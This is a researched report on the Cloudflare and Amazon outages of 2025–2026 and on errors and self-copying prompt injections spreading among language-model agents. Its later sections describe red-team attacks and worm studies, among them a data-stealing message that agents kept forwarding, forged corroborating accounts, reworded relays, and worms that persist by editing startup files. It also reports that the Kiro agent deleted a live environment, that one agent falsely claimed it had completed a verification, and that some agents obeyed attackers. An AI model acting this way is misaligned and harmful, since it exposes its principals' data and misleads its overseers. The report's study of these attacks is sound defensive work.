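At 13:05, engineers switched Workers KV and Access to an earlier version of the proxy, which had the same fault with milder effects. At 14:24, they stopped production of new feature files, and by 14:30 they had sent an older, working file to the whole network. Most traffic recovered, but from 14:40 to 15:30 a backlog of login attempts, some of them retries, overloaded the dashboard. This was a small overload cascade of the kind Motter and Lai modelled. Engineers restored the last services at 17:06.

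The outage took services including ChatGPT, Claude, X, Spotify, Uber and Zoom fully or partly offline, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. In this common-mode failure, seemingly unrelated products broke together because they all relied on Cloudflare's proxy.

Some customers got around the outage by changing their address records so that visitors connected directly to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first such changes at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. X switched at around 13:40 and became reachable again, but without Cloudflare's nearby servers the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. KrebsOnSecurity reported that many other customers could not do this because they couldn't reach Cloudflare's portal or because Cloudflare also managed their address records.

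The companies that did leave Cloudflare also lost its filtering of malicious traffic. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told KrebsOnSecurity that some criminal groups had probably noticed when their usual targets dropped this protection, and he advised companies to check whether attackers had broken in and kept their access. Cloudflare's accidental outage may therefore have made many other companies easier to attack.

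### An AI failure or a configuration failure?

The outage began in an ordinary way, when a query returned too many rows and pushed a program past a limit its developers had not expected it to reach. Engineers at Google had described similar failures years earlier. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined a decade of outages in one of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had more to do with the way the pipeline was distributed over many computers than with machine learning. McGlohon (2021) lists the usual causes as badly validated rollouts, overload, and unexpected interactions between systems. Cloudflare's outage involved all three, if the overloaded dashboard counts as overload.

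*The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) groups the outage with one at Microsoft's Azure cloud service three weeks earlier, which lasted eight hours and also followed a faulty configuration change. The paper attributes both outages to the layer of the internet that connects names to addresses. This explanation fits the Cloudflare outage poorly, since Cloudflare's proxy failed because a file was too large, not because a name lookup failed.

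The case for calling the outage an AI failure rests on the file's purpose. *Code Orange* (2025), a plan Cloudflare published a month after the outage, describes the November change as an automatic update to the company's bot classifier. It explains that Cloudflare constantly updates such models because attackers keep trying to evade them. An update every five minutes means about 105,000 a year. Even if only one file in 100,000 were bad, Cloudflare could expect roughly one bad file a year, and each would go to every machine.

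Cloudflare was more careful with changes it made less often. New versions of its software went first to its own employees, then to customers on free plans, then to growing shares of everyone else, and an anomaly at any stage could trigger an automatic return to the previous version. The company released new versions of the bot model in much the same way. *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* (Means) describes an earlier software update that caused the detector to flag legitimate visitors as bots. Monitoring showed the errors spreading with the release from one group of data centres to the next, and engineers reversed the update before it reached most data centres. The feature file went through none of these stages because Cloudflare handled it as configuration.

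Conventional filters also need fast updates, so the update channel is not unique to machine learning. "Configuration failure" describes the outage more accurately than "AI failure", which is misleading if it suggests that a model made bad decisions. But a threat model that covered only the detector's model and training data would not have included this fault. It would also leave out an attacker who gained control of the query or the file and could then reach the whole network by the same route.

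### The outage of 5 December

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server without logging in. The React team gave it the highest possible severity score, 10.0, as TechInformed (2025) reported.

Cloudflare's proxy holds part of each request in memory to check it for attacks. Engineers began a gradual rollout that raised the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, so that the check would cover larger requests. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size. The tool didn't affect customers' traffic and nobody needed it at the time, so they turned it off through the global configuration system, which changes every server within seconds.

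Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers used a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. It had worked well in earlier incidents, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule that ran another set of rules. The proxy correctly skipped the rule but then tried to read its results, and the program failed because there were none. The bug had been in the code for many years.

From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, websites returned errors if they were on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of managed rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served. The new proxy didn't have the bug. In November the new proxy had returned errors, while the old one kept passing traffic but gave it useless scores. Running two different proxies limited both outages, although Cloudflare was doing so only because it had not finished replacing the old one.

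After the November outage, Cloudflare had promised to add more global kill switches. Such a switch has to reach every server to stop a bad change quickly, so a fault in the switch can also spread to every server. Engineers found and reversed this change much faster than the November one. Automated alerts led them to declare an incident three minutes after the problem began, and the repair took another 22 minutes.

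Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the episode as a trade-off between security and reliability. Waiting would have left customers exposed to a severe flaw, and acting quickly risked an outage. The trade-off explains the hurry, but it does not fully explain why Cloudflare released the urgent change, the larger memory limit, gradually and used the fast route for the change that broke the network, which was a minor adjustment to a tool that nobody needed.

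### The repairs, and another outage

Cloudflare had a review of the global configuration system under way when the December outage happened. It believed that its planned changes would have reduced the damage, but it had not finished putting them in place. Its plan of 19 December set a deadline of the end of March 2026 for the main work:

- gradual, monitored release of configuration changes
- safer behaviour when a component fails
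- emergency access to the tools that staff need during an outage

In the plan, Cloudflare said the outages had exposed a serious gap between how it handled software and how it handled configuration, but it did not say that anyone had knowingly accepted this risk. It conceded that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. If the feature file went out in three steps, with five minutes of monitoring after each of the first two, the last machines would receive it ten minutes late. Checking the number of features before sending the file would take almost no time and would have caught the November fault.

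The repair work caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces them to the rest of the internet. Staff removed prefixes by hand when a customer asked, which was risky, so engineers wrote a program to do it. The program was supposed to request only the prefixes awaiting deletion. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that it left the value of the setting for this blank, so the server returned every customer's prefixes and the program began deleting them all.

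It worked through the list gradually, withdrawing about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes, or 22 a minute, in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, removing them all would have taken more than three hours. The slower pace left most customers unaffected, but recovery took until 23:03, more than four hours after the engineer intervened. The system that would have let Cloudflare quickly restore an earlier state was part of the same repair programme and was not yet in use.

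On 1 May 2026, a month after the deadline, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the programme was complete. A new system called Snapstone now releases most internal configuration changes in stages, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. If the proxy can't read a new feature file, it keeps using the old one, or lets traffic through if there is no old one.

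Keeping the old file does little harm, because a list of features that is a few hours out of date will still catch most bots. Letting traffic through without a working file is a security risk, because anyone who could corrupt both the old and new files could switch off the detector. Cloudflare decided for each product whether to let traffic through or block it after a failure.

Cloudflare says the new process would catch a repeat of the November change after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible for the crashes on the new proxy, which a monitor would detect almost at once. The scores of zero on the old proxy would be harder to catch because the requests succeeded. To detect them, a monitor would have to track scores as well as errors, as Cloudflare already did when it released new versions of the model.

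Cloudflare's engineers had struggled with the kind of mutual dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled. They protected their internal tools with Cloudflare's products, so a network-wide failure could lock them out of the tools they needed to repair it. The company has since built backup routes to 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff practised using them.

Cloudflare also wrote mandatory engineering rules, one of which bans from live code the programming shortcut that led to the November crash. AI reviewers check all of the company's code against these rules and send possible violations to people for review. This applies lessons from one team's mistake to every other team. But because all teams rely on the same reviewers, a type of error that the reviewers fail to recognise could get through in many products at once.

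The dashboard and programming interfaces had another partial outage on 26 November 2026. This time, the outage did not affect stored copies of web pages or the security features on Cloudflare's outer servers, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026).

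## Amazon's outages and its approval rule for AI-assisted changes

AI tools made or suggested some of the changes behind a series of Amazon outages in 2025 and 2026, whereas engineers and a conventional program made the changes that caused Cloudflare's outages. News reports said Amazon responded by requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies this.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

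Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, launched in July 2025. In mid-December, engineers let it change a live system. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). The newspaper reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

The system was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on AWS. The outage was long but did not cascade. Amazon replied that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions and that no customers had inquired about it.

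By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. But employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, though they normally would. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), which gave the engineer wider access than expected. It called this "user error, not AI error" and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

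Amazon is right that a correctly configured role would have prevented the deletion, but the role only made deletion possible, and Kiro selected that action. Engineers often have broader permissions than they would ever use, and their judgement acts as a second limit. An agent given the same permissions may not have the same judgement. In LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), Kashif Nazir of the software company Cloudhouse similarly said that he worried more about permissions nobody had thought through than about insecure AI-written code.

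AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Such a review might well have prevented this outage, because a second engineer can easily see the danger in deleting a live environment.

### The outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. This incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to it, according to internal documents obtained by Business Insider and cited by NDTV.

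This was probably the incident in which, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, the tool did not need permission to make changes, because an engineer who had permission acted on its advice.

The outage of 5 March was much larger. From about 2 p.m. Eastern time, many customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Reports to the tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by 8:16 p.m., according to Insurance Journal (2026). According to the internal documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, and the cause was a change released without the formal documentation and approval process. OpenClaw AI, a software vendor's blog that quotes the documents, adds that a single authorised operator could make the change and that no automated check ran first. If the incident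 of 2 March was the only one that involved AI, no AI tool contributed to this one.

Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that Amazon's control planes, which send configuration and commands to other systems, lacked suitable safeguards, so some updates reached far more of the network than they should have. In some of the incidents since the third quarter of 2025, engineers needed hours to repair corrupted data. Rules requiring two people to authorise a change were missing or bypassed.

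The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March led by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure. Amazon disputed much of the story:

| Subject | Financial Times on the briefing note | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | A "trend of incidents" over recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors | Separate, unrelated incidents within a week, only one of which involved an AI tool |
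| Role of AI | New uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards | Inaccurate advice from an AI tool in one case, and no AI-written code in any |
| Approval | Junior and mid-level engineers need senior approval for AI-assisted changes | No new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |

The two accounts conflict less than they seem. A change that an engineer writes on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted but not AI-written. The note also covered several months, whereas Amazon's reply covered one week. Roytburg reports that Amazon deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to play down the problem.

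Amazon's claim that the cause of the AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because Amazon also says that an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool and that its systems let the mistake spread too far. Both contributed to the outage, although better safeguards in the control plane would also have contained mistakes that didn't involve AI.

### What became of the rule

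Early reports presented senior approval as a new requirement. The blogger John Williams quotes a version of the Financial Times story in which engineers "will now require" it, and Ars Technica put the claim in its headline, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Another version of the story omits "will now", so it is unclear whether the rule was new. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon went further in its denial to Fortune than in its public reply, saying that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes at all.

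Amazon may have dropped a proposal, or the note may have described a practice in only part of the company. Even so, some later commentary treated the rule as established. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon introduced it. The paper also recommends that other businesses require senior review on critical systems.

Separately, Amazon imposed a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems whose failure could directly affect shoppers. The internal documents required two people to review each change, engineers to record it in an approval tool, and automated checks to enforce Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports the reset alongside Amazon's denial of the senior-approval rule. The reset and the denial are compatible because the reset applied to critical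 systems whether or not an engineer had used AI.

A 90-day reset that started in mid-March would have ended in mid-June. In October, Amazon published new guidelines for its software engineers. The accompanying memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), explains that any definition of good AI-assisted engineering would probably look out of date within a year. The guidelines therefore focus on results, and a permanent approval rule for AI-assisted changes would fit poorly with that approach. Amazon also still wants to develop software quickly. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes an AWS team that took an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

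### What a reviewer can see

Many companies could introduce a similar rule, so it is worth asking whether it would have prevented the outages, even if Amazon never adopted it. A reviewer normally sees the lines of code that will change, the author's explanation and the test results. On 2 March, a reviewer might have noticed a mistake in the change itself, but would not have known that the advice came from an outdated wiki page unless the engineer mentioned it. A senior engineer who had learned the system from the same wiki might have relied on the same outdated information as the tool and approved the change.

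Effects on other systems are even harder to see. Someone reviewing the database permissions change that led to Cloudflare's November 2025 outage would have needed to know about a query in another part of the software to foresee the failure. Engineers can use automated tests to look for such dependencies and staged rollouts to limit the damage from those they miss.

The 5 March outage shows another weakness in the rule, which would not have covered a change made without AI. The person who made the change had already bypassed an approval process, so requiring another signature would help only if the software blocked changes that lacked it. A rule based on blast radius, or how much a change could disrupt, would have covered this change whether or not AI wrote it.

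The label "AI-assisted" also becomes less useful as more engineers use AI. Amazon aimed for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If nearly every change is AI-assisted, the rule requires senior approval for nearly every change that junior and mid-level engineers make. The rule also gives engineers in a hurry a reason not to mention that they used AI.

Senior approval is a form of risk acceptance that creates a record and names someone responsible. But a senior engineer on one team may have no authority to accept risks for another. If an approved change to a delivery-time service stops customers from paying, the payments team bears a risk it never accepted. Governments address this by formally authorising whole systems. Amazon's reset came closer to that approach than senior approval did, because it chose systems by their effect on shoppers. The briefing note shows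 that Amazon knew its safeguards for new uses of AI were incomplete, but not whether anyone had formally accepted that risk before the outages.

### How review time grows

Suppose a senior engineer can review ten changes in an eight-hour day, at 48 minutes each, and other engineers submit eight. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from submission to approval is

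T = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes the reviewer can handle per day and λ is the number submitted. With eight submissions, T is half a day. With 9.5, it is two days, and with ten or more the backlog grows without limit. If AI doubles the submissions from eight to 16, the reviewer can keep the half-day wait only by cutting each review from 48 minutes to 27.

Real increases can be much larger. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. At Amazon, many engineers were already spending more of their time checking AI-written code in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. Job cuts may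 have added to their workload. Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

One solution is to reserve human review for risky changes, as *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) recommends. Meta uses a system called RADAR to decide which changes need human review, based on fixed rules, AI review, automated tests and an estimate of how likely each change is to cause an incident. The consultancy Zartis reports that changes RADAR released automatically caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. This suggests that RADAR is good at identifying safe changes, but it doesn't show that skipping human review made them safer, since RADAR selected them for their low risk.

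The size of a possible failure matters as much as its probability. A change with a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage like that of 5 March has an expected loss of 6,300 orders, while a change with a one in ten chance of losing 1,000 orders has an expected loss of 100. A system that ranked changes only by their chance of failure would send the second change to a reviewer and might release the first without review.

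AI can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's proposed changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced AI review. People still approve the changes. The figures show that reviews became more thorough, but they don't measure how many outages the reviews prevented. A model that reviews its own code may also miss the same mistake twice, which would be a common-mode failure. By November 2026, the Claude Code team was combining AI review with several layers of automated checks and risk-based human approval, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

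### Agents on call

Code review happens before a change goes live. When a live service fails, the engineer on call has to diagnose and repair it, often at night and under time pressure. The software developer Boris Tane argues that AI agents can now do most of this work and should respond first. The agents would investigate alerts, fix what they could, and call a person only for a new kind of problem, after collecting the evidence. Tane has founded a company based on this idea.

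Speed is a strong argument for using agents in this way. Cloudflare's engineers took about two hours to identify the faulty file in November 2025, and an agent that could compare recent changes across many systems at once might have found it sooner. Agents are also available at all hours. But they can't respond quickly if a senior engineer must approve every action, so they need permission to act alone.

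In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, worries about that permission, though Hochstein expects agents to resolve many incidents. The argument draws on Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems that a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situation. An agent's complexity lets it deal with varied faults but also makes its behaviour harder to predict. Hochstein expects agents to become less predictable as models improve, and cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 as an example of agents pursuing a goal in ways their operators had not expected.

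Hochstein mainly fears an incident too complex for the agents, in which their repeated attempts to repair the system make it worse. The people who then step in have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may also have to work against agents that are still making changes. The Kiro outage was a small example if, as a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times, engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

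A few bad incidents can cancel the time saved on many ordinary ones. Suppose people take an hour to fix the average incident, while agents fix 90% of incidents in five minutes and make the rest worse. The agents save time overall only if people repair the rest in less than about nine and a quarter hours on average. During a trial with few serious incidents, the agents could look far better than people even if they would do worse in the long run.

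Tane's proposal lets the agent decide when to call for help, but the agent may not recognise that its repairs are failing. An operator could instead set a limit outside the agent's control, for example by suspending its permissions and calling a person after two failed repairs. The operator could also let the agent restart a server or reverse a recent update without asking, but require a person's approval to delete anything. These limits would preserve much of the agent's speed on routine faults, though even a restart can do harm if many agents restart the same service at once.

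## Errors and self-copying messages among language-model agents

One of Amazon's incidents in March 2026 began when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated wiki page. The engineer could have noticed the mistake. When agents read one another's output directly, a mistake or an attacker's instruction can pass through several of them before any person sees it.

Errors don't always grow as agents pass them on. Two studies from 2026 got nearly opposite results. In one, a single false statement spread through whole teams of agents, and in the other, each agent in a chain removed some of the previous agent's errors.

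### A false notice that took over whole teams

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false statement in teams of agents and counted how many agents came to rely on it. The teams ran on six popular frameworks, which are software packages for dividing a job among agents. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents worked in a chain, each passing its output to the next. In LangGraph and CrewAI, they worked in a star, with a supervisor exchanging messages with several workers. In AutoGen and Camel, they worked in a mesh, broadcasting messages to one another.

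The researchers put the statement, a believable but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as having adopted the error if its output stated the claim or depended on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted it, even though some teams included a reviewer or a tester. The error moved down the chains one agent at a time. In the stars, it reached all the workers together once the supervisor had adopted it, and in the meshes it spread almost immediately.

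In the star-shaped networks, an error's spread depended heavily on where it started. An error that started with CrewAI's supervisor reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 15.9%. In LangGraph, the figures were 100% and 9.7%. A worker's mistake can reach the other workers only through the supervisor, so a supervisor that rejects it stops it from spreading to them.

The researchers' model of this process gives each upstream agent that has adopted the error a chance β of passing it on in each round. If m upstream agents have adopted it, a downstream agent adopts it with probability

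1 − (1 − β)^m.

At β = 0.3, one such agent gives a 30% chance and three give 66%. The model treats the three as separate attempts at persuasion even if all of them copied the claim from the same place. Working against this is δ, the share of adopters that drop the error each round. A small error grows if

βρ > δ

where ρ measures how densely the agents read one another. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom.) For six agents in a full mesh, ρ is 5. For a supervisor and five workers who read each other's messages, it is about 2.2. At β = 0.1, the agents in the mesh would have to correct at least half of the errors in each round to stop the growth, and those in the star only 22%.

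This condition fails for one-way chains. Because ρ is zero in these chains, the condition predicts no growth, yet the error reached every agent in at least one of the two chain frameworks. The condition describes errors that loop back, but an error can also pass down a chain without returning. Xie and colleagues call the resulting risk indicator a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor.

Agents have most reason to trust their standing instructions, so full adoption there is not very surprising. When the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it corrupted the final product in at most about 12% of tasks, with one exception at 47%. The claim had much more effect when they presented it as official policy or an urgent security matter, corrupting at least 77% of tasks in every framework except CrewAI, where the rate was between a third and a half.

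### A chain that removed errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studies hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the facts don't support. The main experiment consisted of 500 runs over ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire, and the researchers didn't plant any errors. In each run, one agent answered a question, and each later agent wrote a new answer after seeing the question and all earlier answers. Half of the runs used two agents and half used three.

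The researchers split each answer into separate factual claims. They scored each claim by comparing it with reference facts and by asking a language model to judge it, then averaged the scores. A score of 0 was the best and 1 the worst. From the first answer to the last, the average fell from 0.42 to 0.27 in the three-agent chains and from 0.41 to 0.35 in the two-agent chains.

They also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35% of them and made another 19% less wrong. About 21% remained errors, and 7% got worse. The agents deleted 11%, and in nearly 4% of cases they spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim. Factual accuracy fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, so part of the chain's improvement came from saying less. A single agent that could search documents made more unsupported claims than the chain but was more accurate overall.

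The three models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 went first in all 500 runs, DeepSeek second and LLaMA third. The falling scores could therefore mean that later agents corrected earlier ones, or just that LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims whatever its position.

A separate comparison of all six possible orders helps to distinguish between these explanations. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.26 or 0.27, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 or 0.34, so the choice of last model matters a good deal. But GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first, so reading other models' answers seems to have helped it.

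### When a second agent helps

The results were probably opposite because only the agents in the hallucination study could check what they were given. All three models in that study had presumably been trained on text about photosynthesis, so a later agent could compare an earlier answer with what it had learned. An agent could not have learned in training where an invented project keeps its data, so its only evidence was the notice itself. A second agent adds little unless it has evidence that the first one lacked or ignored.

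Agents also tend to conform to each other. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites earlier findings that an agent can conform to a peer that is wrong, or keep an unsupported premise through later rounds. It also notes that debate between agents doesn't consistently beat a simple vote. Suppose three agents each answer correctly 80% of the time. If they answer independently and vote, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If two copy the third, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and their unanimous vote makes the answer look more reliable than it is.

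An old error is harder to remove because later steps of a project build on earlier ones. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, a correction at the second step had to undo one round of messages affected by the error, while a correction at the sixth step had to undo 3.9 rounds. These figures do not measure how often late corrections fail.

In tasks that Xie and colleagues attacked with a false claim, asking each agent to reread its output before sending it did little good. Only 32% of the tasks ended without the claim in the final product. They then added a program between the agents that split every message into claims, compared these with claims it had already confirmed, and sent contradictory ones back. This raised the figure to between 89% and 94%. Token use ranged from about 21,000 per task to about 56,000 at the strictest setting, compared with 13,000 for self-checking.

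When the program could detect false claims but not block them, it protected 3% of tasks, about the same as with no defence. The program also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built for their tasks. A company wanting the same protection would need a trustworthy record of its own projects, which Amazon's wiki did not provide.

### Microsoft's test of a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted on behalf of a person, its principal, and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5. A timer activated it every few minutes. The agents posted in a forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings, traded goods and paid one another. They had done this for weeks and built up histories and reputations.

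The platform had some safeguards. Agents voted on each other's contributions, and agents with low scores lost access to certain tools. The platform also limited each agent's tool use and made it wait 30 minutes between posts.

In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a single message that led it to reveal private data from its principal's wallet, choose another agent and forward the same instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. After six hops the message came back to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

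By then the loop had used more than 100 model calls, which the principals paid for. It stole data and worked as a denial-of-service attack, since agents that spend their tool budget on such a message may have none left for their principals' work. The wait between forum posts would not have slowed it, because the agents passed it on through direct messages. Messaging, the agent directory and wallet access all worked as intended, and no agent had a software flaw in the usual sense.

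### Rumours and false witnesses

Another attack used one agent's reputation to damage a second agent's. The researchers manipulated an agent into posting a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few others to upvote and comment on it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted the warning. Other agents invented supporting details, and one that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. The first agent's principal had neither written nor approved the post, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker.

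Watts's threshold rule describes this better than simple contagion does. An agent that would ignore one accuser may join in once enough of the agents around it agree, and the votes made agreement more visible. The 42 agents include the few that the researchers prompted. The total isn't enough to judge how persuasive the accusation was without a count of the agents that read the thread and stayed out of it.

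A careful agent might ask for a second opinion before acting, so the researchers exploited that habit too. They registered three accounts with official-sounding names, which all contacted the same agent about an invented audit. Each account named the other two as independent colleagues who could confirm it. An agent that checked the story with them was therefore asking the attacker again. Like two filters that run the same model, the three accounts provided no more evidence than one.

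Many agents complied. One, which heard from all three accounts within eight seconds, named five agents it had exchanged direct messages with and summarised the conversations. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, which could let the attacker influence its later work. One agent reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system logs had no record of this. Some refused, including one that wrote "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research gives no success rate for this attack.

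### Hidden relays

In the fourth attack, the researchers sought one agent's data through an intermediary, without contacting that agent themselves. They asked the intermediary to help the agent settle in and to report what it learned. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questions rather than copying the request, and over five messages the target revealed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact.

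A filter that searched for copies of the attacker's message would have found nothing, because the intermediary had reworded it. Each conversation also looked harmless by itself. An investigator would need records of what each agent had asked the others to do to find the connection. The intermediary had no sign that it was part of an attack, unlike the OpenAI agents that jointly broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In related tests, agents passed invented security alerts on to their principals, so the alerts reached people the attacker had never contacted.

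### The agents that slowed the spread

A few agents became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One, which had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data, began to post frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used the statement's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. New agents adopted the same norms before they had encountered any attacks.

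The privacy statement spread much as the false accusation did, through a popular post that changed how other agents behaved. An attacker could spread bad security advice the same way. Microsoft Research presents the resistance as an early sign, which seems right because it had no matching platform without the statement for comparison. Some of the improvement may have come from the agents' own experience of repeated attacks.

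### From Morris II to ClawWorm

Two years earlier, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) had presented Morris II, a self-copying message that spread between email assistants. These assistants searched old emails for material when they wrote new ones, so a malicious email that an assistant had stored could come up in a later search. The assistant then copied the malicious text, along with private details from other emails, into a message to somebody else. The recipient didn't have to click on anything, but their assistant had to store and process the email automatically.

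*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test that used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, a former American energy company. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, the reproduction number R exceeds 1 if an infected assistant writes to more than five uninfected ones before someone cleans it. The test took place in a controlled set-up, and the researchers did not observe a worm in public email systems.

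Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested self-copying messages in simulated towns where GPT-4o agents met in random pairs. Starting from one agent, the infection reached all 10 agents in a small town in about five turns and all 50 in the largest town in about eleven. Because agents meet in pairs, the number infected can at most double each turn, so reaching all 50 takes at least six turns even if every transmission succeeds.

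The spread depended on agents recalling the message. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model rated them. The infectious message also manipulated the model into raising its rating from about 2 to 10 out of 10. Without this manipulation, agents stopped recalling the message and the infection died out after three turns. A higher rating increased the reproduction number by keeping each agent infectious for longer.

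These 2024 experiments tested older models in simplified settings, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. By contrast, *AgentWorm* (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active copies. The study was originally called ClawWorm, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which covers worms that cross between agent platforms, cites it under that name.

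The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models on an isolated network. In 63% of the trials, the worm installed itself, carried out a harmful action and passed itself on. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the first attempt succeeded in 54% of trials, and allowing up to three attempts raised this to 78%.

The worm persisted because it changed a file that the agent loads every time it starts. In 90 follow-up trials, the change was still in place after five restarts. The worm also spread from agent to agent, averaging 4.8 hops out of a possible five when agents recommended a malicious add-on to one another, but only 3.0 when each agent had to write out the instructions itself. The wording became vaguer and less authoritative each time an agent rewrote it, which made the next agent less likely to obey.

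### What six agents can show about R

In the Microsoft loop, each agent forwarded the message to one other, and all six complied, so the reproduction number (contacts times the chance of acceptance) was

R = 1 × 1 = 1.

At R = 1, an outbreak neither grows nor shrinks, which matches a single message going round in a circle. But the attacker set the number of contacts by asking each agent to forward the message to one recipient. If the attacker had asked for two and agents had complied at the same rate, R would have started at 2. The message would then have reached more than 100 agents in six rounds of forwarding, provided no two agents picked the same recipient.

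Six agents are too few to establish that compliance would have stayed the same. If each agent had only a 61% chance of complying, all six would still comply about 5% of the time. At that rate, a message that each agent passes to one other would reach 2.6 agents on average before stopping. The six decisions also weren't independent, because every agent received much the same message.

If each agent had chosen at random from the other five, the message would have reached all six before any repeat, as it did, only about 4% of the time. The agents therefore probably had some reason to choose a new target, such as a record of who had already taken part. Formulas that assume random contacts would then underestimate how efficiently the message spread in the group, and a group of six can't show how agents would choose from a directory of 100. The test does show that ordinary features are enough to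 keep such a loop going, which tests of single agents could not have shown.

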